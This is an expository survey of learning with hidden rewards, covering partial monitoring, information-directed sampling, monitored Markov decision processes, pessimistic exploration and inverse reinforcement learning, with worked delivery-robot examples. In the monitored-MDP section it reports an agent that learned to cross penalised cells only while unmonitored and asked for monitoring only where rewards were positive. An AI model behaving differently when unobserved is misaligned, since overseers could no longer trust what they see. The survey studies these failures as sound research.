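A problem is *globally observable* if the learner can use observations from any actions to estimate the reward difference between any two actions that might be best. Otherwise, some parameters produce the same observations but have different best actions, so regret grows in proportion to time, as in the impossibility proof.

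A problem is *locally observable* if, whenever two actions compete to be the best, the learner can estimate the difference between them using only observations from those two actions or from others that are not much worse. Every locally observable problem is also globally observable. Easy problems are locally observable, while hard ones are only globally observable.

The spam filter shows why the loss matters. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the filter can send an email to the inbox, send it to the spam folder, or ask the recipient. Misfiling an email incurs a loss of 1 and asking incurs a fixed loss, but only asking reveals whether the email was spam. If a share $p$ of all email is spam, always using the inbox gives an average loss of $p$ per email, and always using the spam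 folder gives $1-p$.

If asking has a loss of 0.3, it is the best option whenever $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. This range includes every case where the inbox and the spam folder are about equally good. The filter therefore gets labels from an option that may be the best one, and the problem is easy. If asking has a loss of 0.6, it is never the best option. When $p$ is near 0.5, the two folders are about equally good, and using either one gives the filter no information. To learn which is better, the filter has to take an action known to be worse than both, so the problem is hard.

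A rough calculation explains the two rates. In an easy problem, the learner gets useful data by acting well. After $t$ rounds, its estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so it loses about that much in the next round. Over $T$ rounds, these losses add up to about $2\sqrt{T}$.

In a hard problem, the learner pays separately for its data. Suppose each survey of the nests costs the robot 1, and $n$ surveys leave an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in its estimate of the hidden cost. If the two routes are nearly tied, the robot may then choose the wrong one and lose about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in every round. Its total loss is about

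$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is smallest when $n = (T/2)^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, the robot should buy about 6,300 surveys and expect to lose about 18,900 in total.

The class also depends on which parameters the learner considers possible. Kirschner and colleagues give an example with two actions and no informative observations, where the first action earns 1 and the second 0 under every outcome. If the parameter is a probability distribution over outcomes, the first action is always best and the problem is trivial. If the parameter can be any short vector, including one with negative entries, the second action may be better and the problem is hopeless. With infinitely many actions, the rate also depends on the shape of the action set, and a full classification is still open.

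### Choosing actions for what they reveal

Posterior sampling and optimism, two popular exploration methods, fail in hard problems. When asking reduces reward by 0.6, it isn't the best action in any model the filter could draw, so an agent using posterior sampling never asks and the filter learns nothing. Optimism, which takes the action that would be best if every uncertain value turned out well, fails for the same reason. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives a similar warning about optimism in monitored decision processes, where the agent sees its reward only some of the time.

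*Information-directed sampling*, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2014, weighs an action's cost against what it reveals. In each round, the learner chooses the probabilities of its actions so as to minimise

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret})^2}{\text{expected information gain}} .$$

Suppose the action that looks best may fall short of the true best by $\delta$ and reveals nothing, while an informative action falls short by 1. The ratio is smallest when the learner takes the informative action with probability $\delta/(1-\delta)$. That is about 11% when $\delta$ is 0.1 and about 1% when $\delta$ is 0.01, so the learner takes the informative action less often as its uncertainty shrinks. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020) prove in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* that this method achieves the best possible rate in all four classes, up to logarithmic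 factors and without tuning.

### Larger problems

Partial monitoring theory mostly deals with small, finite sets of actions and observations. Foster and colleagues' framework, hidden-reward decision making, allows large, structured sets of both. The learner has a class of candidate models, and each model predicts what the learner would observe and what reward it would earn for each decision. Only the final recommendation counts, so the learner can use every round for informative decisions, even if they earn little reward. This is why the decision-estimation coefficient uses one distribution over decisions for exploring and a separate one for the recommendation.

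In this framework, hidden rewards also make a problem's difficulty harder to measure. When the learner sees its rewards and the class of models isn't too large, the coefficient gives the number of rounds needed, up to logarithmic factors. When rewards are hidden, the upper bound on that number can be the square of the lower bound. Foster and colleagues prove that no measure based only on the reward functions and the distances between pairs of models can close this gap.

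Their proof for games compares two classes of two-player games that any such measure would rate as equally difficult. In one class, a learner can get within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium in about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, while the other requires about $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 100 rounds versus 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Finding an equilibrium in a game is itself a hidden-reward problem. At an equilibrium, no player could gain by switching strategy, but players see only their own payoffs, not how much they could have gained by switching. Foster and colleagues also prove the converse. They turn any hidden-reward problem into a two-player game with visible payoffs but so many actions that finding the revealing ones would take far too long.

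In many practical problems, an agent has some information before each decision, as when a spam filter can read the email. Earlier methods for such *contextual* problems either assumed a simple statistical model or had to solve, in every round, an optimisation problem with no known efficient method. In October 2026, Balagopalan and colleagues published the first efficient algorithm that works with general prediction models and achieves the best possible growth rates, $\sqrt{T}$ for easy problems and $T^{2/3}$ for hard ones.

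Their algorithm predicts the probability of each outcome from the context and then applies a simple rule to choose an action. In hard problems, it usually takes the action that looks best, but in a small share of rounds it picks an action at random. In easy problems, it gives an action that looks worse by a gap $g$ the probability

$$\frac{1}{m + \kappa g},$$

where $m$ is the number of actions and $\kappa$ is larger when the learner plans for more rounds. With two actions and $\kappa = 100$, an action that looks worse by 0.1 gets a probability of about 8%, and one that looks worse by 0.5 gets about 2%. The guarantees require that the true outcome probabilities belong to the model class. They also exclude *degenerate* problems, in which some action can tie for best but is never the only best one.

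Balagopalan and colleagues tested the rule for easy problems on a service that answers questions with a weak, cheap language model or a strong, expensive one. Using the strong model carries a penalty of 1, and serving a wrong answer from the weak model carries a larger one, but serving the weak model's answer never reveals whether it was wrong. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 2, the service should use the strong model whenever the weak one is more than 50% likely to be wrong. On 12,648 yes-or-no questions, with nine different penalties for a wrong answer, the new method had a lower average penalty than an earlier method based on confidence intervals. Each method used settings chosen in hindsight, so the penalties in practice would probably be higher.

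The test assumes the strong model is right, so it counts the weak model's answer as wrong whenever the two differ. This assumption makes the hidden reward learnable. If the strong model is wrong about some kind of question, the service can't discover this by comparing the two models, however many questions it answers.

### Rewards defined by their observable consequences

In environments with states, an agent's actions also change the situation it is trying to learn about. Kosoy gives an example of two hypotheses in which an agent always sees the same thing whether it goes left or right. The example is unlearnable because its reward depends on a distinction with no observable consequences. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* compares this to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence has no effect on the world, when she really cares about people in Africa,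 whose health somebody could measure.

The essay therefore defines rewards in terms of observable consequences. An *instrumental state* describes a situation by the probabilities of everything the agent could observe from then on, under every policy it could follow. Two hidden states that give the same probabilities count as one instrumental state. An *instrumental reward function* assigns a reward to each instrumental state and is both continuous and affine. Continuous means roughly that differences confined to the distant future have little effect on the reward. Affine means that a coin toss between two situations has the average of their rewards.

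The affine condition rules out some rewards that seem to depend only on observable facts. Imagine a sealed box with two doors and a red or blue card behind each. Opening either door shows the agent the card behind it and destroys the other card. Suppose the agent wants the two cards to be the same colour. If a coin toss decides whether both cards are red or both are blue, they always match. If the box instead holds one card of each colour and the toss decides which goes on the left, they never match. Either door shows red half the time in both cases, so the agent can't tell the two cases apart. No instrumental reward function can therefore give a reward of 1 for matching cards and 0 for different ones.

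Kosoy proves that the instrumental reward functions are exactly those that an agent can estimate without bias by experiment. An experiment is a policy that stops after a finite time with probability 1 in every environment, together with a rule that turns what the agent has seen into a bounded score. The average score is a continuous and affine function of the situation in which the experiment began. Conversely, any continuous and affine reward between 0 and 1 is the average score of some experiment.

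For the box, suppose the reward is the average of the two doors' probabilities of showing red. The agent can toss a coin to choose a door and score 1 if it sees red. This scoring rule plays the same role as the weights $w_k$ in partial monitoring, because both turn observations into an estimate of something the agent never sees. A single score can be far from the true reward, and in the general theorem it can fall between −2 and 2. The score also describes the situation at the start of the experiment, which may no longer exist by the end.

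Kosoy's example of a shuttered box shows how this conflict can shape an agent's behaviour. An agent that wants paperclips has access to a closed box containing scrap metal and mechanical arms. It controls the arms with levers, and sounds from inside the box give only hints of what is happening there. Opening a shutter gives the agent a glimpse of the metal, but also makes the arms move wildly and ruin whatever they have made. The agent can open the shutter occasionally to test what the levers do, but to make and keep paperclips it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it has learned.

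The robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight is in a better position because it doesn't need to keep repeating its experiment. Once it has learned which metal is heavier, it can apply that result to every later ball.

### Learning such a reward, and surviving to do so

The essay proves a regret bound for problems like the sorting robot's. The bound assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent sees the state. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it knows how the reward depends on them. In every state, it has an experiment that estimates the reward and whose expected length is at most $t_{\text{est}}$. There are also no traps, meaning that starting in the worst state instead of the best one reduces an optimal agent's total reward by at most a fixed amount $\tau$, however patient the agent is.

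The algorithm is posterior sampling with one important addition. Between episodes, the agent stops working and runs the experiment that estimates its reward, so it doesn't rely on informative actions also being the best ones. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average regret per step is at most of order

$$\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\text{est}})\, D\,(1-\gamma)\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}} ,$$

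where $D$ measures how complicated the set of possible reward functions is. This is regret in true reward, not in the perceived effective reward.

The rate resembles that of a hard partial monitoring problem, where the agent also has to interrupt its work to learn about the reward. If we write $T$ for the effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps and ignore the logarithm, the average loss per step falls like $T^{-1/3}$, so the total loss over $T$ steps grows like $T^{2/3}$. The essay gives only an upper bound, though, and leaves problems with hidden states for later work.

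The assumption that there are no traps rules out the agent's own destruction. If we model destruction as a special observation that the agent receives forever afterwards, all situations after destruction have the same observable consequences, so they form a single instrumental state with a single reward. The bodyguard robot from the earlier example would then get the same reward after blocking the bullets whether or not the person survived, so its reward function can't represent the reason for the sacrifice.

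Kosoy considers several ways round this. One is to assume that the agent continues as a "ghost", which still receives observations but can't affect anything. Different outcomes would then count as different states, but Kosoy calls this construction very fragile. Another is to allow unobservable rewards and ask only that the agent act well given its prior, which gives up any guarantee that it will learn. A third is to let the agent consult an advisor who knows which actions are traps. Kosoy expects this approach to lead to a regret bound, but doesn't prove one.

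### Paying for information

In *active reinforcement learning*, the agent decides when to observe its reward, and each observation incurs a penalty. Krueger and colleagues (2016) studied the case in which the penalty is fixed and the agent sees its reward immediately. According to *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, they reported experimental results but no regret bound. Kosoy's framework includes their setting as a special case and also allows the agent to investigate its reward through experiments that take time or change the situation.

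The delivery robot can calculate the exact value of such an observation. Suppose it again knows both success rates, and an inspection that reduces total reward by 5 would reveal whether route A disturbs the birds. If the probability of disturbance $q$ is 0.4, the robot expects a reward of 0.60 per run without the inspection and 0.72 with it. The inspection adds 0.12 per run, so it makes up for the initial reduction after 42 runs. At $q = 0.3$ it adds 0.09 and takes 56 runs, and at $q = 0.7$ it adds 0.06 and takes 84.

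With a discount factor of 0.99, the later rounds together count as 100 rounds, so at $q = 0.4$ the robot should pay up to 12 for an inspection before its first run. At a price of 5, the inspection is worthwhile for $q$ between about 0.17 and 0.75. Outside that range, the robot is confident enough that it does better to risk being wrong.

If the inspection is worth buying, the robot should buy it immediately. Nothing it sees on its deliveries will change $q$, so waiting can't improve the decision. Delaying payment by one round saves 1% of the price, or 0.05, but loses 0.12 in reward when $q = 0.4$. Once the robot has paid, its regret stops growing. Without an inspection, it would lose at least 0.12 per round forever in one of the two cases.

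An imperfect inspection is worth less. If the inspector is right 90% of the time, the saving at $q = 0.4$ falls from 0.12 to 0.096 per round, and the inspection takes 53 rounds to break even.

A weaker inspection may be useful only when combined with another. Suppose $q$ is 0.3 and the inspector is right only 60% of the time. A report of disturbance raises $q$ to 0.39, which is below 0.4, so the robot would use A regardless of the report. Two independent reports of disturbance would raise $q$ to 0.49 and make the robot switch to B. The chance of switching makes a pair of reports worth 0.01 per round, or 20 over 2,000 rounds. A robot that considers one report at a time would never request any, even if each reduced its reward only slightly.

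Often the only source of information is a person who knows what matters. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study an agent that has to learn about its environment and a person's preferences at the same time. Each option produces outcome 1 with an unknown probability $x$ and outcome 0 otherwise. A number $y$ between 0 and 1, also unknown, describes how much the person prefers outcome 1 for that option. The agent never observes its reward, which on average is

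$$xy + (1-x)(1-y).$$

An option with $x = 0.9$ is worth 0.82 if $y = 0.9$, but only 0.18 if $y = 0.1$. The agent learns $x$ by trying the option and $y$ by asking the person. Each question carries a penalty of 1, and the answer is yes with probability $y$.

Several natural strategies for deciding when to ask lead to regret that grows in proportion to time. If the agent asks once every 100 rounds forever, the questions alone add an average of at least 0.01 to its regret per round. If it asks only during a fixed initial period, it may settle on the wrong option and never find out. An agent that knows how many rounds it has can make the initial period longer when there are more rounds, as in the calculation for nest surveys. Posterior sampling also fails, because asking always loses more reward than it gains in that round and so is never the best action.

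The agent does better if it keeps asking, but less and less often, and mainly about options that might still be best. Jeon and Van Roy prove that with information-directed sampling, regret grows more slowly than either the number of rounds or the number of options. Their proof assumes that the agent knows how a person's answers depend on their preferences, just as the delivery robot had to know how strongly the sound meter responded to the birds.

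## How should an agent act when some rewards can never be observed?

Many agents can find out about some of their rewards, for example by buying an inspection or questioning a person, but not about others. Sensors may cover only half of a building, and a supervisor may go home in the evening and miss what happens at night. The agent can learn from the rewards it sees, but it still has to decide how to treat the rest.

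### An environment and a monitor

Parisi and colleagues model this situation as a *monitored Markov decision process*, which consists of an environment and a monitor. The environment has states, actions and a reward. The monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward, and has its own states, actions and reward. At each step, the agent chooses an environment action and a monitor action. It then receives the monitor reward, often a penalty for observing the environment reward, and either the environment reward or a blank. Its goal is to maximise the discounted sum of both rewards, including the environment rewards it never sees.

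For example, a camera over the nests might report the delivery robot's net reward on route A only while the camera is on, and each run with it on might incur a penalty of 0.2. Whether the camera is on is the monitor's state, switching it on or off is a monitor action, and the penalty is the monitor reward. If the switch is at the far end of route B, the robot has to drive there first, so an environment action affects what the robot can observe later. Partial monitoring can't represent such delayed effects because it has no states.

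The camera changes what the robot sees but not what happens to the birds. An agent that keeps these two things apart can apply what it learned under observation to times when nobody is watching. Parisi and colleagues tested several ways of handling blanks on a grid of nine cells, where the goal gives a reward of 1, some cells give −10, and each monitored step carries a charge of 0.2:

- An agent that counted every blank as 0 learned to cross the −10 cells unmonitored, and asked for monitoring only where it would see a positive reward.
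- An agent that learned nothing from steps with a blank ended up asking for monitoring at every step.
- An agent that averaged the rewards it had seen for each environment state and action, and used the average in place of a blank, learned the best policy.

The averaging method provably converges to an optimal policy under three conditions. First, the agent must be able to get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other. Second, the monitor must be able to show the reward for every environment state and action, at least in some circumstances. Third, any reward it shows must be the true one. The delivery robot without a camera does not meet the second condition.

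### Solvable and unsolvable cases

When the second condition fails, several processes may fit everything the agent could ever see. Parisi and colleagues collect them in a set $[m]$, which contains every process that is observationally equivalent to the true process $m$. The members differ only in rewards that the monitor never shows. The process is *solvable* if at least one policy is optimal for all of them:

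$$\bigcap_{m' \in [m]} \Pi^*_{m'} \neq \varnothing ,$$

where $\Pi^*_{m'}$ is the set of optimal policies for $m'$. Otherwise it is *unsolvable*, and no algorithm can converge to an optimal policy in every member of the set.

If the hidden penalty on A is at most 0.1, the delivery robot's problem is solvable, because A is the better route whatever the penalty is. If the penalty may be 0.5, the problem is unsolvable. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a process is solvable only if $[m]$ has a single member. By that definition, the robot's problem is unsolvable even with the small penalty, although the robot can still choose the better route without knowing the penalty.

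The word "hopeless" also has two meanings. In partial monitoring, it covers the delivery robot's problem. Parisi and colleagues reserve it for processes in which the agent can learn nothing about the environment reward, for example because the monitor never shows any. Such an agent can only maximise the monitor reward. The delivery robot's problem is not hopeless in this second sense, because the robot knows what it earns on B.

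### Why optimism fails

Many learning algorithms explore by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of actions they have rarely tried. A common bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of observations so far and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus. As observations accumulate, the bonus shrinks, and the agent stops choosing actions that turn out to be poor.

If the monitor never shows a reward, $N$ never grows. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a bonus of 1 on each route, and the bonus shrinks as the robot sees more rewards there. On B, the bonus falls to 0.1 after 100 runs and 0.01 after 10,000. On A, where the robot never sees the reward, the bonus stays at 1, so the robot keeps driving A to learn a reward it can never observe. Kazemipour and colleagues observed this behaviour when they ran a standard optimistic algorithm in a grid with hidden rewards. The agent kept returning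 to the cells whose rewards were hidden, although the algorithm worked well when they made every reward visible.

Optimism can also stop an agent from looking for rewards it could see. In an example from *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi and colleagues place a small coin and a large coin in a corridor, with a button that turns monitoring on. An optimistic agent that has never seen the reward for either coin assigns both the highest possible value. The small coin is closer, so the agent takes it every time and never presses the button.

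### An algorithm that assumes the worst

Kazemipour and colleagues therefore look for the policy that does best in the worst case, which they call minimax-optimal. They set every reward that the monitor never shows to its lowest possible value, $r_{\min}$, and find the best policy in the resulting process. At first, however, an agent doesn't know which rewards are permanently hidden and which it just hasn't seen yet, so it can't start by assuming the worst. Their algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, uses two kinds of episode to handle this.

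In an *optimise* episode, the agent plans as if each combined state $s$ and action $a$ had the reward

$$\underbrace{\bar r^{\,\mathrm e} + \frac{\beta^{\mathrm e}}{\sqrt{N^{\mathrm e}}}}_{\text{environment}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar r^{\,\mathrm m} + \frac{\beta^{\mathrm m}}{\sqrt{N^{\mathrm m}}}}_{\text{monitor}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N}}}_{\text{transitions}} .$$

Here $\bar r^{\,\mathrm e}$ and $\bar r^{\,\mathrm m}$ are the average environment and monitor rewards seen so far. The count $N^{\mathrm e}$ goes up only when the agent takes an environment action and sees its reward, while $N^{\mathrm m}$ and $N$ count every use of the monitor action and of the combined action. Because the estimates are separate, a reward seen once on route A still applies to A whatever the camera is doing later. If $N^{\mathrm e}$ is still zero, the agent replaces the whole environment term with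 $r_{\min}$, with no bonus.

In an *observe* episode, the agent ignores how much it earns and tries to see rewards it has not yet seen. The planned reward for an action is an upper estimate of the probability that the monitor will show its reward, plus a bonus for combined actions it has rarely tried. After $n$ attempts without success, the upper estimate is

$$1 - e^{-b/n}.$$

With $b = 3$, this is the highest probability of observing the reward that still leaves about a 5% chance of $n$ failed attempts in a row. It is 26% after 10 failed attempts and 3% after 100. The agent therefore gradually stops seeking rewards that stay hidden, without concluding too early that they can never be observed.

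The number of observe episodes grows more and more slowly. In the experiments, it follows the base-1.005 logarithm of the total number of episodes so far. Roughly the first 1,460 episodes are therefore observe episodes, but fewer than 400 of the next 8,500 are.

### What the algorithm guarantees

Let $V_\downarrow$ stand for value in the process where every permanently hidden reward equals $r_{\min}$. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, Kazemipour and colleagues prove that suitable settings give, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

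$$V_\downarrow^{\pi_t}(s_t) \;\ge\; V_\downarrow^{*}(s_t) - \varepsilon$$

at all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, that number is at most of order

$$\frac{S\,m\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho},$$

where $S$ and $m$ are the numbers of combined states and actions, and $H$ is the maximum length of an episode. The last symbol, $\rho$, is the smallest non-zero probability with which the monitor shows a reward. Rewards that it never shows don't enter into $\rho$.

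The theorem guarantees that the agent will come close to the worst-case policy, which may not be the best policy for the true rewards. But the agent's true value is at least as high as its worst-case value, because true rewards can't be lower than $r_{\min}$. For a delivery robot that follows the worst-case policy and uses B, this lower bound is 0.6 per run.

If a camera works on only 5% of runs ($\rho = 0.05$), the robot needs 20 times as many runs to collect the same number of observed rewards. It needs 59 runs to have a better than 95% chance of observing even one. Kazemipour and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this factor of $1/\rho$. With $k$ actions, no states, and rewards that appear with probability $\rho$, finding an action within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes at least on the order of $k/(\rho\,\varepsilon^2)$ trials.

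The other factors make the bound far too large to use as a forecast. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the term $(1-\gamma)^5$ alone contributes a factor of ten billion. The theorem's settings also put all the observing at the start, so the experiments use a more practical schedule that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Tests with hidden rewards

The main test is a grid called Bottleneck. The agent can end an episode at a treasure chest, for a reward of 1, or at some gold bars, for 0.1. Reaching a snake gives −10. Several other cells also give −10, but the agent can never observe their rewards. In the remaining cells, it observes its reward only while a monitor is on. Each step with the monitor on adds a reward of −0.2, and the agent switches the monitor on or off by reaching a button. The worst-case policy takes the shortest path to the treasure that avoids the snake and the cells with hidden rewards,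 and turns the monitor off if it was on at the start.

Monitored MBIE-EB learned this policy, both when the monitor always worked and when it showed rewards only 5% of the time. Knowing in advance how the 5% monitor worked reduced the number of steps the agent needed by 30% on average. The earlier algorithm, Directed-E², kept visiting the hidden cells because it starts with random reward guesses close to zero and its experience never corrects the guesses for those cells. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that it eventually approaches the worst-case policy if its guesses start at −10, so its failure here comes largely from the starting values.

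They also removed parts of their algorithm to see which it needed. Without the observe episodes, a pessimistic agent still succeeded when the monitor always worked, because one visit to a cell showed whether its reward was visible. It failed with the 5% monitor because it gave up on rewards it could have seen after a few visits that didn't show them.

In Bottleneck, the hidden cells are worth −10, as the algorithm assumes, so the test shows that the agent can find the worst-case policy but doesn't measure how much that policy loses when hidden cells are harmless or valuable. The 48 benchmarks from *Beyond Optimism* don't measure this loss either, because the agent can eventually see every reward in all of them. Monitored MBIE-EB did better than Directed-E² on 43 of these benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. This is good evidence that it explores efficiently, but the only evidence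 about its pessimism comes from Bottleneck.

### Guessing hidden rewards from visible ones

Monitored MBIE-EB counts visits to each state, which is impractical when there are too many states to list. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) use neural networks instead. They test this with a robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid, a problem with more than $10^{18}$ states. Watering a dry plant gives a reward of 1, overwatering gives −1, and spilling water on the floor gives −0.2. One network learns to predict rewards from those the robot has seen, and a second uses the predictions to choose actions.

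In one experiment, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. The problem is formally unsolvable because the robot can't observe whether watering plants on the right does harm. The robot still watered plants correctly on both sides because its network treats plants that look alike as having similar rewards. This assumption excludes the harmful case without any evidence from the right side. It happened to be true in this experiment, so the robot's success doesn't contradict the impossibility proof.

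In the next experiment it was false, because Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the unmonitored half, where watering a cactus gives a reward of −1. The cacti look different from the other plants in the robot's input, but the robot watered them about as often because it never observed the penalty.

Five hundred reward networks were trained from different random starting points to make the robot more careful. Their predictions agree for plants whose rewards the robot has seen, but can differ for unfamiliar ones. The *k-of-N* method repeatedly draws $N$ networks and improves the policy's average score on the $k$ networks that score it lowest. Setting $k = N$ maximises the average prediction, while setting $k = 1$ with a large $N$ comes close to maximising the worst-case prediction.

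In this version, the robot could see the results of watering ordinary plants and cacti in the monitored half, but five unfamiliar kinds of plant grew only in the other half. With a single reward network, it watered one unfamiliar kind about 4 times per episode, roughly as often as ordinary plants. The 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 policies both cut this to about 0.8, and watered ordinary plants 16–30% more often than before. The figure of 4 is uncertain (95% interval 0.8 to 8), and the robot rarely or never watered the other four kinds under any policy. Because the experiment counts waterings rather than rewards, it measures how cautious the robot was, not whether the unfamiliar plants needed water.

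### Three rules for the delivery robot

Without a camera or any other information about the birds, the delivery robot can't learn whether a run on A is worth 0.8 or 0.3. It can choose the route with the highest posterior-mean reward, follow the policy with the highest worst-case reward, or minimise its largest possible regret. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) sets out the regret rule for any finite set of possible processes.

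| Rule | Choice | Reward per run if θ = 0 | Reward per run if θ = 1 | Largest regret per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, with q = 0.3 | A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Worst case | B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Minimax regret | A on 40% of runs | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The minimax-regret rule gives the random mixture that reaches the 0.12 lower bound from the impossibility proof. If the robot had to use the same route on every run, this rule would also choose B.

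For partially observable environments, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) suggests a milder comparison, with the best policy in a restricted set, such as the policies that use only what the agent can observe. For the delivery robot, this gives the same result as a comparison with an agent that knows about the birds. "Always use A" and "always use B" require no knowledge of the birds, so both are in the restricted set, and one of them is best in each case.

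Each rule relies on information that the agent can't get from deliveries. Using the posterior mean requires a prior, because the choice of route depends on whether $q$ is above or below 0.4.

The worst-case policy needs no probabilities, but it needs a lower bound on the reward. The robot uses B whenever the largest possible penalty exceeds 0.2, however improbable that penalty is. Even if $q$ were one in a thousand, it would choose B and give up an expected 0.1995 per run. If the designers lowered the largest possible penalty from 0.21 to 0.19, it would switch to A. Designers can also set the bound too low by ignoring what the robot knows. A failed run with disturbance is worth −0.5, so they might enter −0.5 as the lowest possible reward for A. But the robot knows that 80% of its deliveries on A succeed, so its average reward there can't be below 0.3. If the hidden penalty were at most 0.1,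 the correct bound would be 0.7 and the robot would use A, but a bound based on a single failed run would make it use B.

Minimax regret depends on the whole set of possibilities. If the penalty could be as high as $C$, where $C$ is more than 0.2, the robot uses A on a share $0.2/C$ of its runs, which is 40% for a largest penalty of 0.5 and 10% for a largest penalty of 2. Suppose the designers also consider it possible that the robot's visits keep foxes away from the nests, which would make each run on A worth an extra 0.5. With a largest penalty of 0.5, the share rises from 40% to 70%, because avoiding A could now lose 0.7 per run. The worst-case policy still uses B, since a possible benefit doesn't change the lower bound.

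The k-of-N method falls between planning for the posterior mean and planning for the worst case. If the robot draws ten possibilities from its prior and plans for the worst five, it uses A only if $q$ is below about 0.20. If it plans for only the worst one, $q$ must be below about 0.05. The designers need both a prior and a choice of $k$, which sets how cautious the robot is.

### What pessimism gives up

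One objection to pessimism is that hidden rewards may be good, and a pessimistic agent will never collect them. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can go left, up or right. Going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which. After enough attempts it stops going left, even if the treasure is there.

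They reply that the agent can't know about the treasure, and that the worst-case criterion requires it to rule out the left path. They are right that the agent can't know, since no other learner could find out either, but their appeal to the criterion only restates it. An agent that had good reason to expect treasure before it started would earn more on average by going left, and they give it no reason to ignore that expectation. Parisi and colleagues themselves say that the best way to act under this kind of uncertainty is disputed.

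How much reward a pessimistic agent gives up depends on the sizes of the possible gain and loss. With the rewards from Bottleneck, the treasure is worth 0.9 more than the gold and the snake 10.1 less. An agent that maximises its expected reward would go left only if it were more than about 92% sure of the treasure, so for most priors it makes the same choice as the pessimistic agent. For the delivery robot, the possible gain and loss from using A are 0.2 and 0.3, and the two agents choose differently whenever $q$ is below 0.4.

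## What can be recovered from the behaviour of someone who knows the reward?

An agent that never sees its reward can sometimes watch somebody who knows it. Suppose a human courier drove the same two routes for years before the delivery robot arrived. She knows whether route A disturbs the birds and takes it into account. The robot has a record of the route she took on each run, but not of her reasons. Working out a reward function from such a record is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the cost function that an optimal controller minimises can be recovered from its behaviour.

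The courier's choices depend on $\theta$, so her action probabilities don't cancel in Bayes' rule as the robot's own do, and the impossibility proof doesn't apply. Suppose she takes route B on 82% of runs if A disturbs the birds and on 27% if it doesn't. A robot that starts with a 0.30 probability of disturbance and sees her take B once should raise that probability to 0.57, which is enough to make B the better choice.

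This works only if the courier knows about the birds and cares about them as much as the robot's owner does. If she has never heard of them, her choices carry no information about $\theta$. If she knows but doesn't mind, the robot will learn her reward function and wrongly treat it as its own.

### What perfect choices reveal

A courier who always takes the better route reveals little about the hidden penalty for the other. If she takes B, the penalty for A is at least 0.2, but it could be 0.3 or 0.6. The robot doesn't need the exact value while both routes are open. But when B closes and the only other route is a harmless one with a success rate of 0.3, A is the better choice if its penalty is 0.3 and the worse one if it is 0.6.

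The robot at least knows that each delivery is worth 1. Without any such knowledge, a reward of zero everywhere would explain whatever the courier did, because every action would then be optimal. A reward for doing what she does would also explain it, as in Kosoy's construction. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) characterises exactly what remains unknown. Even a demonstrator who takes each optimal action some of the time reveals only which actions are optimal in each state.

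### What noisy choices reveal

A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more, provided that the mistakes follow a known pattern. In the standard model, the demonstrator maximises the discounted reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. The bonus is $\lambda$ times the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The resulting policy takes better actions more often but never rules any action out:

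$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\Big), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') .$$

$V(s)$ is the best value attainable from state $s$, including the bonus, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first. A small $\lambda$ makes the demonstrator nearly perfect, and a large one makes its choices nearly random.

In the one-state delivery problem, only the immediate rewards matter. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the courier's choices are as follows.

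| Hidden cost of A | Value of A minus value of B | Share of her runs on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 38% |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 18% |

With enough runs, the robot can work out the hidden cost from this table, but only if it knows $\lambda$. For example, if she uses A on 18% of runs, the cost could be 0.5 with $\lambda = 0.2$ or 0.8 with $\lambda = 0.4$, and B is the better route in both cases.

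With several states, an action can be attractive because of its immediate reward or because of where it leads. Taking the logarithm of the first equation and rearranging gives the formula of Cao and colleagues:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') .$$

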